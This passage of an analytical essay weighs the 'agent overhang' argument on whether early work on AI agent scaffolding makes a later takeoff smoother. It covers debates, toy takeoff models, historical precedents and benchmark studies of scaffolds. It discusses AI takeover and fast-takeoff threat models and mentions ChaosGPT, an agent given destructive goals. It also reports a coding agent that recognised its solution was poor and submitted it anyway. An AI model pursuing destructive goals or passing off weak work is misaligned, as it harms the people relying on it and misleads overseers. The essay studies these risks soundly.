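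Christiano did not recommend training agents end to end while models are weak, though the overhang argument might also support doing so. He thought that fears of an AI takeover came mainly from scaling up optimisation that people cannot inspect, which fairly describes end-to-end training. His tentatively favourable view of better agents therefore depends on how they are improved as well as when. Habryka suggested that he make this clear by endorsing only agents with readable steps, and Christiano revised his post to specify that he meant improvements to scaffolding.

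In practice it may be hard to develop scaffolding without also developing end-to-end agents. Christiano guessed that a system relying on written reasoning alone would not be competitive enough. He thought the obvious approach was to use decomposition to get better results and then train the model to produce those results directly. He favoured training in which an overseer judges each action and the reward does not depend on what the action leads to, but a company in a hurry could reward success instead. Another participant in the discussion expected massive economic pressure to improve agents once they could compete in many fields, and warned that developers might then train away the readability that had made them attractive. If this happens, better scaffolding brings end-to-end agents closer, and c falls below 1 again.

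### Seth Herd's defence of pushing ahead

Christiano discouraged anyone from deliberately accelerating agents, but Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, was willing to defend doing so. In 2023 he made the best case he could for continued progress on language models, drawing partly on statements by OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He called their logic obviously self-serving but pretty solid in this form.

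Herd's argument starts from a scenario in which language models can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, but nobody discovers this for another five years. By then there may be so much computing power that the first attempt to build AGI succeeds, with no public discussion beforehand and little work on alignment.

Herd also saw only one practical alternative to language models, an agent built by reinforcement learning, and he thought humanity's chances would be much worse with it. People can give a language model agent its goals in ordinary words, such as an instruction to support human empowerment, and the agent at least summarises its thinking in words. Herd feared that if progress on language models slowed, reinforcement learning agents could overtake them before anyone saw that those agents were dangerous.

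One critic replied that overhangs were not a good way to think about the problem, because the link between an overhang and a disaster looked flimsy. In the critic's view, the usual story depends on some other developer scaling up without restraint at the end, and people then use this imaginary developer to justify doing the same now.

The critic also thought that current work was adding to the stock of easy improvements. To use large amounts of computing power well, a laboratory needs suitable model designs, training methods, efficient low-level code, data and data centres. Chipmakers had also begun to design products for large models, with a lot of memory close to the processors. Publicity and published research were removing all these barriers to newcomers. The critic compared this stock to fissile material and argued that anyone who fears a fast takeoff should want less of it to exist.

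This challenges the premise that easy improvements are limited and that using one now leaves fewer for later. If each improvement makes two more possible, early work adds to the stock of easy improvements and c is negative. The premise seems sound for something like a check that stops Auto-GPT from recording uploads that never happened, but much less sound for general knowledge of how to build and run very large models. Christiano allowed for this difference in his estimates, putting clawback well below zero for computing power and above zero for software.

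Herd agreed the odds would be much better if everyone went more slowly. But he thought individuals who stepped aside would slow progress only slightly and would leave the overhang to others nearly as competent. He said regulation was a separate matter because it would slow everybody. He thought getting nearly everyone to pass up such opportunities would be even harder than solving alignment.

Another participant rejected the choice between language models and reinforcement learning. They argued that developers would build agents from language models regardless, so each advance in the models made those agents more capable and left less time for alignment. Agents built by reinforcement learning alone seemed far off to them, partly because fewer people were working on them, and they saw no clear reason to race against such agents.

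Herd's preference for language model agents also depends on how faithfully their words reflect their reasoning. He acknowledged as a serious problem that researchers could often change an intermediate answer in a chain of thought without changing the final answer. As a partial remedy, he proposed giving the model a new prompt for each step, containing only the relevant material from memory, so that it would answer each question separately and a misleading line of thought could not build up. He didn't claim that this solved alignment. It would also do little about the agents Habryka expected, which start as language models and then learn to plan through reinforcement. Those agents would still be called language model agents, but they would share much of what Herd disliked about the alternative.

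### What others would have built anyway

Herd's point about people who step aside raises the question of whether others would have done the same work soon anyway. One participant in the debate over Christiano's post wanted to ask this before applying any other test, and the advice is quite different depending on the answer.

The example was ChaosGPT, a version of Auto-GPT that somebody had given destructive goals. Suppose evaluators test a new model before release by gradually imitating ChaosGPT in a controlled environment. If people are going to build something similar within days of the release, the test is useful because evaluators see the result earlier and under safer conditions. This holds even if Christiano is wrong about clawback. But building a better ChaosGPT than anyone would otherwise have tried, or building it much sooner, is probably a bad idea without some further argument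 for it.

The formula can show why. Let g be the number of days by which the work appears sooner than it otherwise would have, and let i be the value of what the evaluators learn, measured in present days:

**net value = g × (cv − 1) + i**

In a pessimistic case where c is 0.5 and v is 1, each day of speed-up loses half a day. If others would have built the same agent three days later, the loss is a day and a half, and a moderately informative test is worth that. If they would have needed six months, the loss is about 90 days. The size of g does not affect whether speeding up is good or bad in itself, but it determines how much this matters.

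Christiano believed that g was usually small for general ideas about agents. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he cited chain of thought, which several people had discovered separately, as well as Auto-GPT and LangChain, a toolkit for building programs around language models. He wrote that people had independently developed and explored such tools several times, and that the tools caught on before they worked. He expected the laborious work of adapting models to particular fields to matter more than any such general invention.

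This weakens the objection that safety researchers hasten danger by improving scaffolding, but it equally weakens the case for early work. Researchers still have a reason to test agents, and perhaps to build the ones the tests require.

Nobody knows in advance what others will try, so many cases fall in between. Also, if several companies apply the test to one another, each may build a dangerous agent because it expects the rest to, although none would have started alone. The participant who proposed the test did not think this applied to ChaosGPT, which somebody was going to build whatever OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic did. The participant thought most cases were like ChaosGPT because the large laboratories had too little advantage over everyone else.

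The excuse that somebody else would have done it is more convincing for scaffolding than for end-to-end training. A single programmer can write another Auto-GPT in a few weeks, but training a large model on thousands of long tasks takes money and access that few organisations have. If Habryka was right about the method, a laboratory's decision to wait could make a real difference.

Companies also have some control over what outsiders do. Most people who experimented with agents in 2023 reached GPT-4 through OpenAI's paid interface, and OpenAI could have restricted them. *The Agency Overhang* recommends limits on fine-tuning for this reason, and warns that open access would become very dangerous if scaffolding alone began to produce large gains. A company that allows such experiments cannot then argue that they are beyond its control and that they therefore make its own work on agents harmless.

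## Formal models and comparisons with other technologies

Christiano did not publish the analysis behind his belief that clawback, the time returned later for each day gained now, is positive. In late 2023, one writer built a small mathematical model of overhangs and another searched the history of technology for examples. Both wrote mainly about a pause in AI development, so their findings apply to agents only indirectly.

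### Three pools and a fixed threshold

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, posted in November 2023, treats AI progress as the gradual emptying of three pools. They contain the extra money that laboratories could spend on training, the possible gains in hardware efficiency (computation per dollar) and the possible gains in software efficiency (capability per unit of computation). Capability is the sum of three logarithms:

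**capability = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)**

Because the logarithms add, a tenfold improvement in any of the three factors contributes one order of magnitude. Spending ten times as much on training therefore has the same effect as finding an algorithm that needs a tenth of the computation.

The model covers the "explosive takeoff", a period of very fast progress that begins when AI systems can do most mental work, perhaps 90% of it. The author places the start at a capability of 36, equivalent to 10^36 units of computation, and the end at the point where all three pools are empty. Before takeoff, each pool loses just under 4% of its remaining contents a year. During takeoff the basic rate is a hundred times higher, but the author divides it by a delay for each pool, since a new supercomputer takes many months to build. Takeoff speed, in orders of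 magnitude per year, is then:

**takeoff speed = amount left in each pool × its rate of use, added up over the three pools**

Takeoff always starts at the same capability, so the total left in the pools at that moment is always the same. Laboratories can only change how that total is divided among the pools. In an invented example, the pools hold 20 orders of magnitude in total, and takeoff begins once laboratories have used 10. In the table, a rate of 4 means that a pool would empty in three months if it kept draining at its initial speed.

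| Pool | Size | Left at takeoff, equal rates before it | Left if investment runs down three times faster | Yearly rate of use in takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Hardware efficiency | 4 | 2 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Software efficiency | 12 | 6 | 6.9 | 4 |
| Total left | | 10 | 10 | |
| Takeoff speed | | 28 | 30.7 | |

Faster spending brings takeoff forward, so researchers have less time to improve software beforehand. More of the remaining gains are then in software, the pool that is used up fastest. In the author's own run, peak speed rises by about the same proportion, from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year, when laboratories use up the investment pool three times faster before takeoff.

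### Many copies of one researcher

The increase is much larger when the author accounts for AI systems doing the research. A laboratory can use the computer that trained a model to run many copies of it. The author calculates that a hundred times as much spending trains a model ten times as large on ten times as much data, and that the bigger computer can then run ten times as many copies. The author also assumes that a hundred times as many identical researchers produce only ten times as much research. Together, these figures imply that the software pool is depleted at a rate proportional to the fourth root of investment.

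In the invented example, investment at takeoff is about 16 times as high (1.2 orders of magnitude) when laboratories spend faster. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so the software pool empties twice as fast and takeoff speed is about 58 instead of 30.7. With this effect included, the result of the author's run rises from 24 to 52.

Most of the increase therefore comes from the assumption about copies, since the pools alone produce an increase of only a tenth. The author warns that this effect could be greatly overestimated, partly because developers will find ways to spend more computation on each answer, which leaves room for fewer copies. The author also describes all four speeds as illustrations and says the relative increase matters more than the numbers themselves. The post took only 33 hours to write, and the author says it may be wrong in important ways.

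### Why scaffolding does better than scaling

Better scaffolding counts as software progress, so it draws on the pool of potential progress that contributes most to takeoff speed. Elaborate scaffolding also makes each AI researcher expensive to run, because the agent calls the model many times for each task. In the author's example, a laboratory pays a thousandfold premium for massive scaffolding and gets 10 AI researchers in 2029. Without the scaffolding, it would have to wait for a better model in 2030, but could then run 10,000 AI researchers at once. Under the author's rule for identical researchers, the 10,000 would do about 32 times as much research as the 10.

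The example works only if 10 researchers are enough to start a takeoff. They would add little to the human effort already going into AI, however good they were. Progress might then continue much as before until a cheaper model made 10,000 copies affordable in 2030, and the jump would come at the same time as it would have otherwise. People would still have had a year to study such systems in small numbers, which is close to what Zvi hoped for from early agents.

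The author similarly thinks a strong open-source community might slow takeoff, because most open-source developers cannot afford huge training runs or chip design and so work on software. A pause that stopped software research while chips and budgets kept growing would have the opposite effect, because more software improvements would remain to be found when takeoff began.

These results partly match Christiano's guesses about clawback, which favoured software over hardware, since in the model faster hardware progress leaves more software gains for takeoff. But Christiano also thought that buying up the available chips in 2023 would leave less room for a jump later. The model's author once thought that early investment might soften takeoff, but changed position after working through the numbers. The exception is if takeoff is so far off that laboratories will have reached their spending limit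 by then anyway. In that case, early spending does not affect takeoff speed and gives researchers longer with capable models.

### Where the result comes from

The model assumes that each pool of improvements has a fixed size, so every improvement used now leaves one fewer for later. The overhang argument starts from the same premise, so the model can't be evidence for it. If some software advances open the way to others, as one critic of Seth Herd argued, early work could leave as many improvements available as before.

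A commenter on the post objected that the investment pool grows too. In the commenter's view, what matters is the share of the world's AI chips that goes into the largest training run, and spending on those chips was doubling every couple of years. If laboratories raise their share early, the unused stock has less time to grow. For example, an unused stock that doubles every two years grows eightfold in six years, which adds 0.9 orders of magnitude to the pool. The commenter concluded that the model underestimates the benefits of spending quickly. The author found the point interesting and offered to check whether it was easy to correct.

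The fixed threshold matters just as much, because it means that reducing one overhang must increase another. But a takeoff might depend on a particular ability, such as staying on track through a weeks-long research project. Better agents could then trigger it at a lower total capability, when all the pools were fuller than the model allows. This is roughly the danger that *The Agency Overhang* identified in GPT-4.

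The author checked the result against the published model behind a longer report on takeoff speeds. Raising the growth rates of investment in that model also raised its maximum takeoff speed. This agreement is weak support, because the author took the base-case takeoff date, around 2040, and some of the assumptions from the same report. The author claimed only that the two analyses plausibly point in the same direction.

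The model also does not count the time lost before takeoff, so a policy that brought takeoff forward by five years and made it slightly slower would register as an improvement. In terms of Christiano's trade, the model describes the later days but leaves out the present days given up for them. It also has no separate pool for agents, so it does not show how much of the remaining software progress is scaffolding. If that share is small, even a complete set of well-built agents would hardly change takeoff speed. Another commenter added that technical limits determine the speed only if nobody is in control, since a strong agreement among developers could keep progress far below the maximum.

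### The search for precedents

If unused improvements regularly cause jumps, other technologies should show such jumps too. In late 2023, a researcher looked for them in 21 case studies by AI Impacts and the 135 entries of the Performance Curve Database, most of which track a technology's average cost and output. The researcher examined several hundred graphs for a clear trend, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the trend.

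A technology counted as an example only if its graph had the right shape, its pause had an outside cause such as a war or a regulation, and better inputs explained the growth afterwards, as better chips would for AI. The researcher separately considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again, and found no good examples.

The land speed record came closest to showing an overhang. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War moved industry to more urgent work. Drivers set no new records until 1947 and made no significant progress until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years, but they did not quite return to the trend of the 1920s and 1930s before another pause.

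Progress in two other technologies followed the pattern expected from an overhang, but had a different cause. Progress in fibre-optic cables paused because the next generation needed three separate changes to work at the same time, and then caught up completely. Particle accelerators improved in bursts as each new design replaced one that had reached its limits. Alcohol in the United States met the condition of a ban that later ended, and industry in general became more efficient during the ban, between 1920 and 1933. The researcher found no usable price data, but people drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

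Readers proposed warships as a comparison, because the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted new battleships and the United States built an enormous fleet after the limits had lapsed. One reader gave tonnage figures of about 2 million for 1940 and 11.3 million for 1945. The researcher found a pattern resembling an overhang for the American navy, and perhaps for the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. A naval history writer then persuaded the researcher not to trust the data, which mixed warships with support vessels and seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. The larger problem is that the United States was at war and would have built many ships after 1941 with or without a treaty, so the increase is little evidence of how much the treaty had held back.

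The researcher suggested several reasons why catch-up growth is rare. Governments seldom lift a restriction completely. American biologists, for instance, stopped experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them under strict guidelines the following year. A ban also drives away investors and students, who may not return quickly. And if a technology accounts for much of the demand for its inputs, stopping work on it also slows progress on those inputs. Jet engine development did not depend on demand from racing drivers, but AI accounts for much of the demand for advanced chips.

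Some readers thought the evidence supported the opposite conclusion. One argued that worldwide pauses in important technologies hardly ever happen, so a lack of jumps after them shows very little. This is a serious weakness in the evidence, because only a handful of the several hundred graphs seem to include a long stop with an outside cause while the inputs kept improving. Another reader said that deep learning had its own precedents for such jumps, since new hardware had often let researchers quickly beat the best existing results with previously impractical methods. A third pointed out that AI systems, unlike faster aircraft, might design their successors.

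The comparison is even looser for agents, because nobody had banned work on scaffolding and Christiano's argument concerned neglect. The land speed record may be a better example of neglect than of a ban. Private teams could buy jet engines from about 1958, but none broke the record with a jet car until five years later. The researcher noted that these cars cost at most tens of millions of dollars and that somebody might have built one sooner if the record had mattered more. If so, easy improvements stay unused longest where little money is at stake. Auto-GPT's popularity suggests that agents were already attracting attention that would shorten such a delay. Agents could also improve suddenly, as in the fibre-optic case, because several technical obstacles are overcome at once. More money for scaffolding in 2023 would not necessarily have prevented that.

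### Overhangs as an argument against a pause

The overhang argument was used publicly mostly in the debate over an AI pause. Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire*, an entry in a September 2023 forum debate, contains a typical version. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar buys had doubled about every 2.5 years. Belrose expects chip development to continue during a pause, so AI systems would run at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. Lifting the pause gradually would soften the resulting jump, but she doubts politicians would manage a careful schedule.

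Belrose also points out that existing models would keep improving during such a pause. Language models do better when they can produce many ideas, compare them and check their own work, which cheaper computing makes more practical. So a halt to large training runs would push developers towards scaffolding, and they might use up much of the agent overhang while the hardware overhang grew.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, written in August 2023 and published later, replies to this whole line of argument. It compares capability rising from 0 to 10 points one point at a time with capability rising all 10 points in the last step, after a long pause. Smooth progress gives people more time with powerful models. But a pause also delays everything, and the paper argues that anyone who claims a side effect outweighs the main one should have to show it. A pause would also slow investment in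 chips, algorithms and training staff. Much of the work has to happen in sequence, so laboratories could not make up the lost ground at once.

The essay offers a useful test of whether an overhang does harm, based on how quickly laboratories would use it up after a pause. Suppose the last stage before superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would take two years without a pause. If laboratories also needed two years to use up the overhang after a pause, researchers would lose no time with powerful models. They would lose a lot only if the overhang disappeared within months. The author finds that unlikely for AI as a whole, since chip factories and data centres are slow to build. It is much more plausible for scaffolding, which is ordinary code that developers can copy in a day. The essay's argument therefore works well against concerns about a hardware overhang but is considerably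 weaker against concerns about an agent overhang.

More recent writers put less weight on overhangs. Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that AI has little or no compute overhang, because each breakthrough has arrived roughly as soon as hardware allowed and further jumps keep running into shortages. This argument is about chips, so an agent overhang could still exist.

In a 2026 essay on restraining AI development, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, lists overhangs among the ways restraint could do harm, since a society that has not adapted to the built-up progress might suffer when it arrives. He gives more space to other dangers, especially the concentration of power, and still supports preparing to slow down. He thinks it is misleading to picture a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. He would prefer restrictions that apply again at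 each new level of capability, with a way to approve the next step once it is safe enough. Under such a system, the built-up progress would not all become available at once.

Software is harder to hold back. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause, though AI systems that do research could speed it up again. He therefore thinks restraint based on computing power is feasible for at least a few years, but is much less sure about decades.

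Such a limit would differ from the pause that the November 2023 model's author warns about, because software would keep improving while spending stayed flat. Under the model, that should slow takeoff. But the model also assumes that laboratories need time to build new supercomputers once takeoff begins. If data centres had already accumulated chips for other uses, a laboratory could rent them immediately and use up the pool of investment much faster than the author assumed.

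Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a different view of when to stop. He considers only the interests of people alive now, who will die of other causes if they wait too long for the medical advances that superintelligence might bring. For many settings of his model, the best course is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, and Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* lists a compute overhang among the ways he thinks a pause could backfire. A short pause would at least keep that overhang small, since at Belrose's rate of hardware progress, six months adds about 15% to the computing power a dollar buys. It would not limit progress in scaffolding in the same way, because developers could keep improving scaffolding on older models throughout the pause.

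## Experiments on how much scaffolding adds to a model

The overhang argument works only if better scaffolding can add a lot to a model. Since 2023, researchers have measured this effect by removing parts of an agent, comparing an agent with a larger model, and running the same model in different scaffolds. Some experiments found no detectable effect. In one case, a different scaffold raised a model's score from 17.5% to 98%.

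### Voyager without its parts

Voyager, the Minecraft agent that Habryka accepted as a good example of useful scaffolding, dates from May 2023. The program around GPT-4 proposed tasks that suited the agent's abilities and surroundings. In a desert, for example, the agent learned to collect sand and cactus before it dug for iron, according to The Decoder's *Minecraft bot Voyager programs itself using GPT-4*. The program saved working code in a skill library so that GPT-4 could build complex skills from simple ones. It also gave GPT-4 game messages and error reports, and had the model check whether each task was complete.

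An appendix to *Voyager* (2023) lists six parts that the developers removed or replaced one at a time. In one version, the agent drew its next task at random from 101 items. In another, it followed a fixed list of ten steps from chopping wood to mining a diamond. Without the self-check, GPT-4 revised its code for three rounds and moved on. The developers also had GPT-3.5 write the code while GPT-4 still chose the tasks and checked the results, so the model's contribution can be compared directly with those of the scaffolding.

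The tests showed that the scaffolding mattered, and the full agent discovered 63 different objects. But Minecraft suits this kind of agent unusually well, because the game runs code and returns text that shows immediately whether an action has worked. Auto-GPT had no such check on whether its web pages had reached a server.

The results of removing one part of a scaffold at a time are also hard to add up. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, concludes that the parts depend on one another and that researchers cannot evaluate them in isolation. A skill library, for instance, may help an agent much less if it receives its tasks in random order.

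### Training compute as a common unit

Nobody can easily compare a gain in Minecraft objects with a gain in points on a mathematics test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit of an enhancement. The calculation has four steps:

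1. Measure the performance p of a model with training compute C and no enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that an unenhanced model would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The main example of an agent is LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), which explores several next steps, estimates how promising each one is, and reflects on its failures. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 inside LATS outperformed GPT-4 given only a few worked examples in its prompt. OpenAI had not disclosed the training compute of either model, but common estimates were about 2 × 10^24 operations for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. An unenhanced model would therefore need more than ten times GPT-3.5's training compute to match the agent, so the compute-equivalent gain is above 10. However, the agent uses about 5 × 8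 × 2 = 80 times as much computation per answer, because it considers five options at each of up to eight steps and calls the model twice per option.

The method gives a far less reliable figure for HotpotQA, a question-answering test. LATS beat a simple ReAct agent by 39 points. GPT-4, trained with about ten times the compute of GPT-3.5, scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the gain from LATS is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. But only two data points determine that line, and the paper calls the estimate very uncertain.

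Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20, while fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If training compute grows fourfold every year and nothing else about the models changes, a gain of 2 equals six months of progress, the size of the jump in the invented 2027 example. A gain of 10 equals about 20 months.

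Little of this evidence concerns scaffolding. The review also covers tools, prompts, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. It gives a figure for only one scaffolding method, LATS, because there was too little data on the others. The ratio also has no meaning for many agents, because a bare language model cannot play Minecraft or browse the web, and no amount of extra training would let it match an agent that can.

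Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and instead used results from the papers that introduced the enhancements. Those papers' authors may have been tempted to pick tests that made the gains look large. For example, chain of thought improved a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters, or weights, on two sets of mathematics problems by more than growing it to 540 billion would have. The larger model is about 9 times as large, which gives a gain of about 9. But the larger PaLM was trained too little for its size, and newer models produced much lower estimates.

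Gains also depend on the task. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, had a gain above 20 on arithmetic and factual questions. It had no significant gain on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

The gains from several enhancements probably don't multiply. If they did, five enhancements with a gain of 5 each would have a combined gain of 3,125, and the review predicts diminishing returns well before that. In a follow-up for SaferAI, which assesses the risks of AI models, Eli and Joel tried to estimate how fast such gains grow over time. They concluded that the existing data were insufficient and that researchers needed to run experiments on how well enhancements combine.

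In the review, larger models often gained more than smaller ones from the same enhancement, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to use tools at all. This pattern supports the overhang argument. If scaffolding follows it, experiments on weak models underestimate how much scaffolding could improve a strong one.

### METR's 195 tasks

METR gave even its weakest agent a loop and some tools, which avoided the problem of the bare model. In a March 2024 report, it compared six versions of a GPT-4 agent on 195 tasks from 12 families. The tasks included building a simple web service, repairing broken servers and using a browser to answer difficult questions. Each agent could use 500,000 tokens per task, and performance had levelled off by that point.

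Three versions used successive releases of GPT-4 with the same basic scaffolding (a short prompt and the ability to run Bash and Python commands). The other three used the June 2023 release and changed the scaffolding. The margins below are 95% confidence intervals, which METR calculated by resampling the tasks.

| Model | Scaffolding | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 before post-training | Basic | 5% ± 2 |
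| GPT-4, June 2023 release | Basic | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 release | METR's most elaborate version | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4, meaning everything it did to the model after the initial training on text, raised the success rate by 26 percentage points. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 raised the success rate of METR's best agent by about as much.

METR's own work added another 8 points, a gain that was not statistically significant. Over about a year, its staff added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the strongest version, the agent generated eight possible actions at every step, and a second model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one. The 8 points therefore include some training as well as scaffolding.

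METR also ran a version of Auto-GPT from August 2023 and a ReAct agent built with LangChain. Both did noticeably worse than the basic agent with the same model. This suggests that Auto-GPT's wrapper did cause some of its failures, as some people had argued, and that a short prompt and two tools were enough to fix those failures. A year of specialist work improved on the basic agent by too little to confirm with 195 tasks.

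These results fit Habryka's view that training would matter more than scaffolding. They are also some evidence against the idea that independent developers could use up the overhang. OpenAI had already achieved most of the measured gain by June 2023, less than three months after Auto-GPT appeared. It did this by changing the model's weights, which outsiders could not access.

The numbers could be too high or too low. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the untreated GPT-4, so it may have overestimated the effect of post-training. It also chose tasks whose difficulty was likely to separate these agents, which exaggerates all the differences. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public interface, and it left out some obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. It expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

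### Commercial agents against a plain loop

By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had put a great deal of engineering into their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and optimised each agent for its company's own models. If poor scaffolding was limiting what models could do, these products should have beaten a simple loop.

In February 2026, METR used time horizons to test how much scaffolding adds to a model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a plain ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in METR's Triframe scaffold. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals.

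METR then resampled its results many times, a method called bootstrapping, to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so METR's scaffold looked somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier tests with other Anthropic and OpenAI models had shown no major improvement either.

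One possible explanation was that the commercial agents had run out of tokens. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens per task, and its results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at that limit. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed.

The records of individual runs suggest a better explanation, which is that Codex and Claude Code are mostly for people who check on the work as it goes along, while METR's tasks run without human input. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, though there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last step of a four-step plan, recognised that its solution was not very good, and submitted it anyway.

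METR thought that minor changes, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, might make the commercial agents moderately better. It also used the general GPT-5 model, although OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex might suit Codex better. METR doubted that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon. A smaller gain is still possible, and if the overhang argument is right, even a 50% increase would be worth having early.

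### One model in several harnesses

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) reported much larger differences. GAIA tests general assistant work, including web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Starace registered the hypotheses in advance and ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

The three scaffolds were a ReAct loop, one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and one in which the model wrote a complete plan without using tools and then carried it out. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% with the planner, actor and rater but only 56% with ReAct, while GPT-5.5's scores varied by just 6 points. Added structure could lower scores for Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. It scored 22.6% on the easier questions when it had to plan first, about 23 points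 below its best result.

On the harder questions, Opus gained at least as much from scaffolding as the weaker Anthropic models did, although Starace had expected stronger models to depend on it less. The overhang argument depends on such gains persisting, because they could not cause a late jump if they disappeared as models improved.

But the design of the loop probably contributed less than 28 points. The ReAct agent had a web browser instead of the search tool the others had, and it had no text editor. In Starace's statistical model, the two scaffolds with identical tools helped Opus by similar amounts, so the large gap appears only where the tools also differed. The 28-point figure also excludes attempts that failed because of an error in Anthropic's interface. If those attempts count as wrong answers, the gap shrinks to 14 points. Neither figure is ideal, because the error occurred when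 agents fetched web pages and may have affected some kinds of question more than others.

Starace also left the models' reasoning mode off, partly to save money. The planner may therefore have done some of the reasoning that Opus would normally have done itself.

A month later, in a workshop paper for the ICML machine learning conference, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) reported that success rates varied little between harnesses, but token use varied enormously. They ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, with a limit of 15 minutes per task.

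| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus: tasks passed | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: tasks passed | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, mainly because it processed much more text per turn. The largest difference in success rate was 8 points. With MiniMax, the 95% interval for the difference between Goose and OpenCode ranged from Goose being 18 points lower to the two being equal.

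With 50 tasks, each task is worth two percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The paper's own counts also differ by four points in one case. A 38% pass rate for Goose with MiniMax means 19 solved tasks, but the breakdown of failures lists 17. Vats and Golev also gave all three harnesses largely the same system prompt, including advice on debugging and testing. Prompts are part of scaffolding, so any benefit from that advice would have raised all three scores without showing up in the differences between them.

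An agent may also solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Liu and Han (2026) measured this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by repeating runs without changing anything. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal loop in which the model can use only a command line. The main comparison used tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software. On the 45 hardest, a repeated run typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching to another harness also changed 13%, while switching to another model changed 26%.

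No harness led consistently across the models. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2) when averaged over four models and a larger set of 445 tasks. In another check on the 45 hardest tasks, Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, removed its command line, or used a release from a year earlier. Each change left Claude Opus 5 within one task of its usual score. They also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, in which token use nearly doubled without a significant gain in score.

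Some combinations of model and harness did show differences. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set, and 34 of its attempts ended when a reply hit the length limit. Claude Code prompted the model to continue in such cases, but OpenCode did not. Raising the limit increased OpenCode's successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts on the affected tasks, which suggests, but does not prove, that the limit was part of the problem. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

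These comparisons use too few tasks to reliably detect small differences. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, and that one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of 5 points four times in five. A year of work on Claude Code could therefore have added several points on the hardest tasks without anyone noticing.

The cost differences were smaller than one might expect from Vats and Golev's token counts. Liu and Han priced the tokens at the vendors' rates, which include large discounts for text the model has already processed. With some models, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but with another it cost three to four times as much. Cheaper agents could still matter for a takeoff. If a new harness cut the cost of each AI researcher by three-quarters, a laboratory could run four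 times as many on the same budget, even if none was more capable.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows a far larger effect. ARC-AGI-3, a test by the organisation ARC Prize, puts agents in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. An agent must work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how efficiently it acts compared with people.

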